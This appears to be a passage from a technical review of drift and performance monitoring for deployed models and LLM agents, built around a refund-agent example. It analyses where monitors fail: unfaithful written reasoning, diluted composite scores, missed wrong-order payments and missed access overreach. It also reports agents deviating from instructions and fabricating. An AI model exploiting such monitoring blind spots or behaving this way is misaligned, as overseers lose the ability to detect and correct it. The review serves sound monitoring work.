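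Białek and colleagues compared the methods on US census data, using 959 combinations of model and dataset. They split the later years into windows of 2,000 cases and measured the gap between each estimate and the actual accuracy in that window. They expressed this gap in standard errors, a measure of how much accuracy typically varies by chance between windows of that size. The second measure, F1, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

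| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error, and the paired differences were statistically significant but small. For a model that is right 88% of the time, one standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. PAPE was off by about that much, while a team that assumed its February accuracy still held would have been off by about 1.2 points. Even if the true accuracy never changed, that assumption would be off by about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.6 points, because of chance variation, so PAPE has little room to improve. When performance moved by less than two standard errors, the old figure was good enough. The estimators helped more with larger changes and with F1. Three of the four authors work for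 NannyML, the company behind the library, so an independent comparison would be useful.

ATC beat the alternatives on Garg's benchmarks but hardly improved on doing nothing in the census tests. Garg's tests used mostly images and large shifts, whereas the census tests used tables and mostly small shifts. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found in simulations that plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators, and that the ranking depended heavily on the case (*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, 2025). A team therefore can't assume that the best estimator in someone else's tests will be the best on its own data.

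Newer work mostly refines the same approach. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence separately for each class, because a correction that is right on average can greatly overestimate or underestimate performance on a rare class. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several ways of turning a model's raw outputs into a confidence score. They tested it on natural and medical images in 6,572 settings and report a 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. MOVAL takes as input one raw score for each of a fixed list of classes.

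None of these estimators would detect the change in refund policy, because the requests look the same as before and the confidence of a model that has only the old rule doesn't drop.

### Testing for harmful shift

Some researchers try to build an alarm that goes off only when a shift is likely to reduce the model's accuracy. This is easier than estimating how accurate the model is now.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents a method called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new cases. Agreeing on one more training case counts for more than disagreeing on every new case, so a classifier can disagree only where this doesn't reduce its agreement on the training data. Each later classifier works on the new cases where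 the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model. Detectron repeats the procedure on unseen cases from the old distribution and compares the two disagreement rates. If the rate is much higher on the new cases, the training data don't determine the answers there, and the deployed model is partly guessing. Detectron therefore measures the risk of error rather than actual error, because those guesses may still be good.

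Detectron has to train models for every test. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with D3M, which learns a range of plausible final layers for the model during the original training. At each check, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is higher than, say, 90% of the rates recorded on reference samples.

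Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The table shows the share of tests that raised an alarm with only 50 new cases. Black box shift detection is an ordinary drift test that applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to the model's outputs.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Photographs, newly collected | Tissue slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
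| Black box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The researchers allowed each method a false alarm rate of 10%, so the drift test's 12% on the photographs is about what it would score if the data had not shifted. Larger samples would help the drift test, but the gap at 50 cases is wide. D3M's results on the heart data varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 33 points. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, where its accuracy hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, and the drift tests raised more. This is some evidence, from one dataset, that a test like D3M can ignore a harmless shift.

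Amoukou and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, build a second model that predicts the monitored model's errors. Using labelled reference data, they choose a cut-off on the predicted error so that at most 20% of the cases above it are false discoveries, meaning cases where the monitored model did fine. In production they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen. The test remains valid however often the team checks it, whereas repeated checks of an ordinary significance test make a false alarm more likely.

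The guarantee on false alarms assumes that cases which look risky but are fine don't become more common. Suppose the error model treats expensive orders as risky. In February it flags 10% of requests, made up of 8 percentage points that the agent gets wrong and 2 that it gets right. After the holidays, the shop receives many expensive but simple requests, and the flagged share rises to 16%, with 8 points wrong and 8 right. The test still subtracts only the 2 points measured in February, so it puts the error rate at 14% or more and raises a false alarm.

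The error models in these experiments were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Even so, the method caught 83% of the harmful artificial shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from other states and later years, the method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm would therefore deserve attention, but a week without alarms would be weak reassurance, since the method missed about half of the harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) continues this work. It bounds false alarms and also aims to shorten the average delay before a correct alarm.

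All of these results come from datasets whose labels the researchers had but set aside, which is common in this field. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluate it in live production, and 45 contain no formal evaluation.

### Why the estimators don't carry over to agents

Unlike a bank, a team running an agent usually can't add one of these estimators to its drift score. This makes Rath's complaint about missing ground truth stronger for agents than it first seemed.

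Detectron and D3M are hard to apply to an agent, partly because it doesn't choose from a fixed set of classes. Both methods count how often two models give different answers, which is simple when the answers are "fraud" and "not fraud". Two runs of the refund agent will almost always differ in wording and may differ in the order of their tool calls, even when both are acceptable. The team could reduce each run to its outcome (issued, refused or escalated) and treat the agent as a three-class classifier. But this would count a run as correct if the customer was owed a refund and got one, even if the agent refunded the wrong order or never checked the customer's identity.

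Nor does an agent come with a calibrated probability that its whole run was right. A language model does assign a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a probability of 99%, the whole reply had a probability of about 13%. But that is the probability of that exact wording, and many other wordings would have served the customer just as well. A longer reply would score lower without being any worse. Working step by step has its own problem. Six steps that each succeed 98% of the time would give a success rate of 89% if errors were independent and every one were fatal. In practice, a wrong order number at step 2 can spoil everything after it, while a failed lookup may do no harm if the agent tries again. (Researchers have developed better measures of a language model's uncertainty, but these also need checking against labels.)

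The estimators also require the model to stay the same. Garg and colleagues assume a fixed classifier, and the calculation with easy and hard requests assumes that February's 95% and 60% still apply. If the provider replaces the model behind the API, those figures describe the old model. Even if the model stayed the same, Detectron would be impractical for a team that uses a provider's model, because it needs the original training data and the means to train similar models.

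Policy changes are also a bigger problem for agents, because a shop can rewrite its refund policy in an afternoon, while a bank's definition of default may stay the same for years. The team could treat the policy text as part of the agent's input, since the agent looks it up during the run. A policy change would then count as input drift, and the right answer for a given request and policy would not change. But every current case would contain policy text that appears in no reference case, so the team would have no comparable reference cases to reweight.

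Some of these methods can still help monitor an agent. If the shop uses a conventional classifier to score requests for fraud before the agent acts, the team can monitor that classifier with CBPE or PAPE. For whole runs, the method of Amoukou and colleagues is probably the easiest to adapt, because it doesn't need classes or calibrated probabilities. They point out that any score correlated with error could replace their error model, so the team could use any score that tends to be higher for bad runs.

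A drift score would still need labelled runs to set the cut-off, perhaps many. Białek and colleagues excluded any test with fewer than 6,000 labelled reference cases. At ten minutes of review per run, labelling that many would take 1,000 hours, and the team might have to start again whenever the provider changed the model or the shop changed its policy.

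## What goes wrong when the index is applied to an agent's traces?

Rath's second complaint about PSI is that agent behaviour has many dimensions. The refund team has to decide which parts of a run to count, and how to count them, before it can compute an index.

### Changed combinations

Suppose the agent verifies identity in half of all runs and issues a refund in half of all runs, in both windows. PSI is zero for each variable, but how often the two actions occur in the same run might still have changed a great deal.

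| Identity verified | Refund issued | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 25% | 0.118 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 25% | 0.322 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 25% | 0.322 |
| No | No | 45% | 25% | 0.118 |
| PSI | | | | 0.88 |

The share of refunds going to people whose identity the agent hadn't verified has risen from one in ten to one in two, so the identity check no longer affects who gets paid.

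A team that thought to compute the index on this pair's combinations would see the 0.88. But 20 yes/no variables make 190 pairs, and even checking every pair can miss a change. Suppose half the orders are expensive, and the agent verifies half the customers regardless of price. In February it paid 70% of verified customers and 30% of the others, also regardless of price. In March it pays 90% of verified customers and 10% of the others on cheap orders, but 50% of both groups on expensive orders, where a mistake costs the most. Each pair among price, verification and payment has the same distribution as in February, so the index is zero for every pair. It rises to 0.22 only when computed over all eight combinations of the three variables.

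Earlier papers on drift describe this problem. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) points out that the interactions between features can drift while each feature's own distribution stays the same. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives a small example in which a model's predictions change although the distribution of each of its three variables does not. A bank has some protection against this because its scorecard combines the attributes into a score, and PSI on the score will often rise when the relationship between the attributes changes. The obvious equivalent for the refund agent is the outcome of the run, but the share of refunds in the table stays at 50%, so it doesn't reveal the change.

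Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested PSI and other methods on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In these streams, each feature keeps its distribution while the features' relation to a class label changes. PSI and the other one-variable tests for categorical data detected nothing in four of the families. They detected a change in the fifth because a flaw in the program that generates the data also rescaled a column. Tests that compare whole rows detected the change in all five.

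That comparison somewhat favors the whole-row tests, because the researchers gave them the label column as well as the features. The fairest evidence comes from two families in which a column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also had the label and still found nothing, although its correction for testing many columns also reduced its sensitivity. Some drift scores for agents, including Rath's, are designed to address this gap by combining many variables or comparing sequences.

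### More sequences than runs

The team could instead treat each whole sequence of tool calls as a bin. With ten tools and five calls per run, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, so a window of 1,000 runs would have 100 times as many bins as runs.

An agent uses only a few tool sequences for any one task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences per task. But a shop receives many kinds of request, so its windows will contain many sequences that occur only once. If a sequence appears in only one of the two windows being compared, PSI is infinite.

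Grouping the rare sequences under "other" solves this but can hide important changes. Suppose "other" covers 10% of runs, and the agent starts paying without an identity check in another 2% of runs, using a sequence it has never used before. "Other" rises to 12%. If the common sequences keep their relative shares, PSI is 0.004, far below the usual alert thresholds.

Binning runs by their exact sequence of actions can also exaggerate harmless changes and miss harmful ones. *GraphACM* (2026) notes that measures based on exact matches treat two sequences as different if one contains a single extra action. If a model update made the refund agent look up every order twice, every run would fall in a new bin, though customers would notice at most a short delay. But if the agent made a payment on the wrong order, the sequence would stay the same.

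A joint index also becomes harder to interpret as variables are added. If the variables are independent of each other in both windows, the PSI of the combination is the sum of the separate PSIs. A yes/no variable that moves from 50% to 55% has a PSI of 0.01. Thirty such variables have a joint PSI of 0.30, a material change under Lewis's bands, though each has moved by only five points. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) makes a similar argument about a drift measure with a maximum of 1, which approaches 1 and stops being informative as dimensions increase. The paper recommends also examining single variables and small combinations, but acknowledges that nobody can inspect every pair when there are very many.

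### Turning a trace into variables

Most of a trace is text, which has no natural bins, so the team has to convert it into categories, counts or embeddings. Each conversion loses some of the information in the text. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

| Variable | Example for the refund agent | A change it could miss |
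|---|---|---|
| Category | Request concerns damaged goods | Harder cases within the same category |
| Count or length | Four tool calls, a reply of 60 words | A payment on the wrong order |
| Share of calls per tool | A quarter of all calls are identity checks | Checks made after payment instead of before |
| Transition | A payment directly follows an identity check | A wrong amount |
| Argument | Refund of $60 | A false claim in the closing message |
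| Embedding of the closing message | A list of several hundred numbers | Order 4417 in place of 4471 |

In the last row, the two messages differ only in the order of two digits, so their embeddings would probably be almost the same.

Researchers have built long lists of such variables. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes each run of a coding agent by features such as its number of steps, average message length, variety of actions and amount of repetition. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 318 features, of which 107 concern word use. The other 211 record how often each kind of action occurs, which actions occur together or follow one another, and whether they come early or late in the run.

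Zhao and colleagues had another language model label 947,383 steps by action. If a team did the same, a change in the labelling model could shift the share of each action even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

Yagubyan's experiment shows that the amount of change a monitor reports depends heavily on which part of the trace a team chooses. It compared repeated runs of the same task by the same model. Similarity of tool order averaged 0.87, where 1 means all ten runs called the same tools in the same order. Agreement on arguments, measured as the overlap between the values passed at each step, averaged 0.69. The final texts were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. These differences are not drift, because neither the model nor the task had changed. Yet a monitor that binned exact replies would report an almost complete change every week, while one that binned tool order would report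 little.

Some columns need to be removed before the team computes anything. Pullu and colleagues planted a change partway through a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, then tested the table column by column. The test raised an alarm at every position, both before and after the change, which they attribute to columns that behave like identifiers. Traces are full of order numbers and timestamps, which are always new. The number of days since delivery is a more useful variable than the delivery date.

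### Dependence between steps and runs

The chi-square limit for PSI assumes independent cases, but tool calls within a run usually depend on one another. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that each decision depends on the run so far, so a small difference in a tool's reply can make two runs diverge even if the model picks its words without randomness. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of the first differences between repeated runs occurred in the first two steps.

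Suppose the shop compares the shares of five tools across windows of 1,000 runs, with five calls per run, and treats the 5,000 calls in each window as independent. If some runs keep repeating one tool, calls in the same run will tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of the shares is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the formula assumes. The 5,000 calls contain about as much information as 1,670 independent ones, and a test meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of unchanged windows would raise one in about 53%.

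The limit for independent calls can also be far too high, and the team could then miss a small but real change. This happens if every run calls each of the five tools exactly once, because each tool's share is then 20% in every window, with no random variation. Counting runs instead of calls avoids both errors. For instance, the team could track the share of runs that include an identity check, counting each run once as a yes or no.

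Runs can also depend on each other, because many agents store notes about a user and read them in later runs. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant memories change what an agent does. They generated 105 scenarios in which an agent performs a professional task with a single tool. They ran each scenario with no memories about the user's habits, with five or six mundane ones, and with five or six that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift in the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue, which calls for comprehensive rather than quick validation. A rule-based check then counted how many critical settings were worse than they had been without memories.

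The eight models degraded between 5% and 12% of the critical settings with mundane memories, and between 38% and 83% with memories that showed a trait. The effect persisted when three common memory frameworks handled storage and retrieval. These frameworks often dropped the personal context, so a private preference reached the model as a general instruction.

The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures are a worst case and don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. The experiment also covered only single tool calls. Still, the tool was the same in every condition, so PSI on tool shares would have been zero. PSI on the affected setting, "validation mode", would have moved, but only if someone had chosen to monitor that setting would the change have been noticed.

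When an agent has memory, thirty requests from one customer share the same notes, so they provide less statistical information than thirty independent runs. The notes may also change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually make stored knowledge less accurate. A note that a customer once received a goodwill refund might become a note that the customer is entitled to refunds. The agent would then behave differently in March than in February, even with the same model, instructions and policy.

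### Task mix, models and software

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on the task, so a change in the mix of requests can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the refund agent needs four tool calls for a simple request and nine for a disputed one. If disputed requests rise from 20% to 40%, the average run grows from five calls to six. PSI on run length is then 0.20, high enough to call for an investigation, even though the agent handles each kind of request exactly as it did before.

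Vague requests may have a similar effect. In Yagubyan's experiment, agreement on arguments averaged 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for the others. A week of unclear customer messages could make the agent's behaviour more varied even if the agent had not changed.

Zhao and colleagues faced this problem with a collection of 345,667 published runs by 80 models on 12 kinds of task, from which they analysed a sample of 27,803. The runs came from 50 harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. Before they could compare models, they had to remove the effects of task and harness statistically. Even then, only 179 of the 318 features were stable, meaning that random halves of the runs by one model on one kind of task gave similar averages. For 118 of these, differences between models on one kind of task also tended to appear on others, and 79 of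 those 118 separated the models clearly.

Part of that instability comes from small samples, because the researchers used at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. A team with 1,000 runs a day would get much steadier averages, but more data wouldn't help with the features that depend on the task.

A new model can change the wording of a trace without doing worse work. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models use less cooperative language, such as "we", "you" and "please" (a correlation of −0.68 with release date). Across models, this trait also correlated with slightly lower task success (−0.31). If the shop's provider upgraded the model, an index on word use could jump in a week when refund decisions were as good as before, or better.

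### The same outcomes by another route

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons. A test on the approval rate would not detect this change, which someone could exploit with a new kind of application. They call standard drift tests such as PSI "necessary but insufficient" for agents. The credit example is invented, so it shows that such a change is possible, not that it is common.

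The refund agent could change in the same way. In February it might refuse a fifth of requests because they arrive too late, and in March a fifth because the customer's message is too short. PSI on outcomes would be zero. If the team had recorded days since delivery, PSI on the combination of days and outcome would rise, so this is partly another case of changed combinations. The change is harder to detect if the reason appears only in the agent's written reasoning, or doesn't appear at all. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring that reasoning, but acknowledge that it's only a proxy for how the agent decides.

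A new route may also be just as good as the old one. If the agent starts reading the delivery date from the courier's record instead of the shop's, it could still make all the same decisions.

### What PSI is still good for

PSI works reasonably well for quantities that have one value per run and a modest number of bins, such as the category of the request, the number of tool calls and the cost of the run. Tool-call shares are also useful if the team allows for the dependence between calls. These indices take very little compute, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

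Suppose runs with more than 15 tool calls rise from 1% to 4%, perhaps because a lookup has started to fail and the agent keeps retrying. With two bins, PSI is 0.04, which counts as stable under Lewis's bands but is more than five times the 5% limit for 1,000 runs per window.

If the team already knows which combination is dangerous, it can record that combination as a single yes/no variable, such as "paid without an identity check". In the first example, this variable rises from 5% to 25%, which gives a PSI of 0.37. The two percentages are easier to understand than the index, so for a yes/no variable the team may as well plot the percentage. An index is more useful for a variable with 20 categories, where nobody wants to compare 20 percentages every week.

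Some failures show up in distributions before they show up anywhere else. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation and decision system that showed users increasingly repetitive content while its accuracy measures stayed healthy. Session depth fell, but the click rate stayed flat. The team confirmed the problem only after one to two weeks, when it measured how varied the outputs were and how many different creators appeared in a session. Pandey gives no production data for this case, and the system sounds more like a ranking model than an LLM agent. The team also measured variety directly instead of using PSI.

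PSI would probably have caught it, judging by a simulation in the same paper. Pandey generated five weekly windows of 100 outputs and kept accuracy between 86% and 88%. The outputs came from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. If the categories had equal shares and the team replaced each zero with 0.0001, PSI would be about 4.3 in the third week, above the 5% limit of 0.60 for samples this small.

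Pandey's entropy score, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread, rose only slightly, from 0.965 in the first week to 0.973 in the fourth. This is because it was scaled to the number of categories still in use, and the outputs were spread evenly over the remaining eight. PSI keeps the reference window's categories, so categories that disappear still count towards the index.

Another of Pandey's cases resembles the refund agent more closely. The first step of an automated process confused a client with a near-duplicate record. Later steps fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it, and each passed its own checks. The team noticed after several days, when the distribution of final decisions spiked for unusual cases. An index on those decisions could have alerted the team, but someone would still have had to open the traces to find the wrong record.

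## Do drift scores designed for agents work better?

Several researchers have proposed drift scores that use more of a trace than PSI does. None of the papers introducing them compares them with PSI on the same runs, so a team has to judge the scores by their design and by how well similar monitors have worked on real agents.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's replacement for PSI, the Agent Stability Index, combines twelve components in four groups of three. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath averages the components in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results.

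| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between predicted and actual accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Share of calls per tool; order of calls; distribution of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
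| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often a person has to intervene |

The index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Some of the components are closely related to PSI. The one for tool shares is a chi-squared statistic and the one for arguments is a KL divergence, so each compares the distribution of a single variable in two periods. The component for the order of calls adds something PSI lacks, since it would change if the refund agent started paying before it verified identity.

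The calibration component compares predicted with actual accuracy, so a team can't compute it without labels.

The bigger problem is that the average dilutes each component. A tool-use component counts for 0.25 / 3, or 0.083. If the order of calls became completely different and its component fell from 1 to 0, an index of 1.00 would fall only to 0.917. All three tool-use components could collapse and the index would be exactly 0.75, which still isn't below the alarm level. (Rath's simulated systems started at about 0.94, so for them the collapse of all three would raise an alarm, but the collapse of one would not.)

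A harmless change can also move the index more than a dangerous one. Suppose the refund agent makes four tool calls per run and swaps the last two, so that it pays before it verifies. If the sequence component falls to 0.5 because half the sequence has changed, the index drops by 0.042. Suppose instead that a model upgrade changes the agent's wording but none of its decisions. If the similarity of answers falls to 0.8, the similarity of reasoning to 0.4 and the stability of length to 0.6, the index drops by 0.107.

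The refund agent also works alone, so the coordination group has nothing to measure. If the team fixes that group at 1, the weighted average of the other nine components must fall below two-thirds before the index raises an alarm.

The windows are also small, with 20 reference interactions and 50 current ones in Rath's setup. With ten bins, the formula for the average PSI when nothing has changed gives 9 × (1/20 + 1/50) = 0.63. That formula is unreliable for so few cases, but any divergence between such small samples will be mostly noise. Waiting for three low windows in a row may not help much. If the windows move forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so a chance dip in one will probably appear in all three.

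Rath reports that systems with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for systems above 0.85. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, so this gap reflects the simulation's assumptions about how drift affects success. The comparison is also partly circular, because human interventions lower the index and the drifted systems needed 0.98 of them per task, compared with 0.31 for the stable ones.

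*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, nonetheless presents the index as a way to quantify drift and classifies four of its components as measures of consistency.

### Comparing written reasoning

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj want to catch an agent whose reasons change while its decisions stay the same, as in their credit example. For agents in the highest risk tier, the team collects at least 500 validation runs, and people check the reasoning in at least a tenth of them. The team then embeds the written reasoning from each run and averages the embeddings to get a baseline. In production, it averages the reasoning embeddings from the latest 100 runs. The drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

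Even a healthy agent's average moves a little, because each window contains different runs. The team measures this movement with a bootstrap. It draws 500 validation runs at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It then draws 100 in the same way, averages those, and records the distance between the two averages. After 1,000 repetitions, it sets the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the pairs exceed. The procedure works because the sample sizes match those used in production.

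A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 validation runs into two halves and measuring the distance between them. Chance alone produces an average distance proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the two sample sizes. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250, but 0.012 for a baseline of 500 runs and a window of 100. A healthy window therefore typically lies about 1.5 times as far from the baseline as the two halves lie from each other. With the 128 numbers per embedding used in the simulation, chance distances cluster tightly around their average, so most healthy windows exceed the threshold. The shortcut flagged roughly 90% of healthy top-tier agents, when it should have flagged 5%.

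The shortcut can also make the monitor too lenient. Agents in the lowest risk tier had only 50 validation runs, so each half contained 25, fewer than the 100 runs in a production window. For one of these agents the shortcut gave a threshold of 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and the agent's drift triggered only the milder of two warnings.

With matched sample sizes, the monitor passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. This tests only the statistics, because the embeddings were synthetic vectors rather than embeddings of a language model's reasoning. The planted drift was also large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

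An average can hide shifts that cancel out. We can picture each run's embedding as an arrow on a clock face. In February, every arrow points to 12. In March, half the runs have become too lenient and point to 2, while the other half have become too strict and point to 10. Each run is now at a cosine distance of 0.5 from the baseline, but the average still points to 12, so the drift score is zero. The average arrow is half as long as before, but cosine distance ignores length. The team could catch this change by also tracking each run's distance from the baseline.

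Rare changes barely affect the drift score either. Suppose an agent paid without an identity check in 2 of its latest 100 runs, and the vectors representing its reasoning in those 2 runs are at right angles to all the others. This adds about 0.0002 to the score, a hundredth of the threshold for top-tier agents in the simulation.

Even a perfect comparison of the texts would not show whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that parts of the input can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, and that this varies with the model and the task. The refund agent might pay because the customer sounds angry, but write that day 19 is within the limit. If anger began to affect its decisions in March, its written reasoning could still look the same as in February. The people who check the baseline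 can likewise tell whether an argument is acceptable, but not whether it determined the decision.

The score can also rise when a new model weighs the same facts in the same way but expresses them differently. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the team to suspend the agent and build a new baseline whenever the model changes. This is hard to do if the provider doesn't announce the change. They treat a large and lasting shift as a reason for someone to read the traces, which seems about right.

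### Joint anomaly detection

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is, given how those values normally vary together.

This helps with the problem of changed combinations. In the earlier example, the agent verified half its customers and paid half of them, and the two actions usually occurred together. Let x be 1 if the agent verified the customer and −1 if it didn't, and let y be the same for payment. The correlation between them was 0.8 in the reference window, so the squared distance of a run is

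D² = (x² + y² − 2 × 0.8 × xy) / (1 − 0.8²)

A run in which the agent both verifies and pays the customer, or does neither, has a D² of 1.1. A run in which it does only one has a D² of 10. The share of runs with a D² of 10 rises from 10% to 50%. But paying an unverified customer and refusing a verified one both give a D² of 10, and the refusal may be correct. The distance also relies on correlations between pairs of variables, so it would miss the earlier change that appeared only when price, verification and payment were combined.

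AMDM tracks about 15 metrics and expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its recent average. It combines them into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human factors and cost. It raises an alarm if any score moves too far from its moving average, or if the Mahalanobis distance of all five together exceeds a limit it should exceed by chance about 1% of the time.

Shukla compared AMDM with simpler monitors on simulated workflows in which agents began to deviate from their instructions.

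| Method | Average time to detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for each metric | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The combination did better than either part alone, but these results are averages over only ten simulated runs. Shukla also writes that AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits across the kinds of anomaly tested, but the paper's table shows a gap of 6.7 seconds. The paper describes 8,400 events from a production assistant, in which two people had marked the anomalies, but gives no separate results for them, which would have been more informative than the simulations.

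The part of AMDM that watches each score could miss a slow decline, because it compares the score with a moving average that falls too. With Shukla's default setting, each new moving average is one quarter the latest score and three quarters the previous average. A score that falls steadily settles below its moving average by three times its drop per step, so one that loses 0.01 per step stays only 0.03 below, however far it eventually falls. Comparing every week with a fixed reference window, such as February, would eventually reveal the decline.

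### Similarity to anchor texts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool for detecting "persona drift", in which a coding agent forgets the user's instructions or repeats mistakes the user has pointed out. The team writes short anchor texts that describe good and bad behaviour, such as checking a live website after an update (good) or assuming the update worked (bad). The tool embeds each message from the user and finds the three good anchors and the three bad anchors most similar to it. The drift score is the average similarity to those good anchors minus the average similarity to those bad ones, and a low score triggers a warning.

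The tool scores the user's messages, not the agent's actions. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to skip the emailed code and pay. The message resembles a bad anchor about missing identity checks, so the tool may raise an alarm even if the agent insists on the code. If another customer politely reports a cracked kettle and the agent pays without checking their identity, nothing in the message would trigger an alarm.

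Wang reports an AUC of 0.92 on 100 invented messages, half of them good and half bad. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance level. A keyword search reached 0.62, and embeddings with a generic list of bad behaviours reached 0.75. However, the AUC was 0.84 before Wang added ten anchors based on messages that the tool got wrong in the same test. The largest improvement, from 0.51 to 0.79, came from rewriting abstract maxims as concrete sentences, so results depend heavily on how well someone writes the anchors.

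The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on messages from real coding sessions, labelled by another language model. The section on this test lists its results as still to come, so the figure needs confirmation. Wang also tested whether the warnings changed what agents did, using 20 messages and six models. The average score for safe behaviour, assigned by a judge model, rose from 0.830 to 0.840, well within chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved by 0.071, but this would not be significant after a standard correction for the four behaviours tested.

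### Tests on real agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested several monitors on 2,823 recorded runs. The monitors were trained only on healthy runs to detect departures from them in the text, tool calls, timing and errors. They included a Mahalanobis distance and a small recurrent network that predicted each step from the previous ones. Most of the failures were planted, so Dubey knew when they began.

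The main monitor caught some kinds of failure much better than others. Across nine sets of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of the cases where an agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those where a tool returned the wrong document. On an outside collection of unsafe runs, it caught 51% of those where an agent used more access than it should have, and 4% of those with inaccurate information. For the refund agent, this suggests that a monitor might detect endless retries but would probably miss a payment based on the wrong order.

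The baseline was also specific to one model. When Dubey calibrated the main monitor on one model and used it on another, with the same tasks and tools, its AUC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.89. A team whose provider replaces the model would therefore need a new set of runs known to be healthy, which requires some labelling.

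Naturally occurring failures were even harder to detect. Monitors calibrated on healthy runs and then applied unchanged had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.42 on these failures, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. The monitors caught one of three fabrications. These samples are tiny, but they are a reason not to rely on results from planted failures.

Production data from Microsoft show another limit of combined scores. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called ProxyDrift, which compares test sets with users' requests. It sorts requests by 21 variables, such as intent, tone and length, and computes a Jensen-Shannon distance for each. It then combines the distances into one score, giving less weight to variables that overlap.

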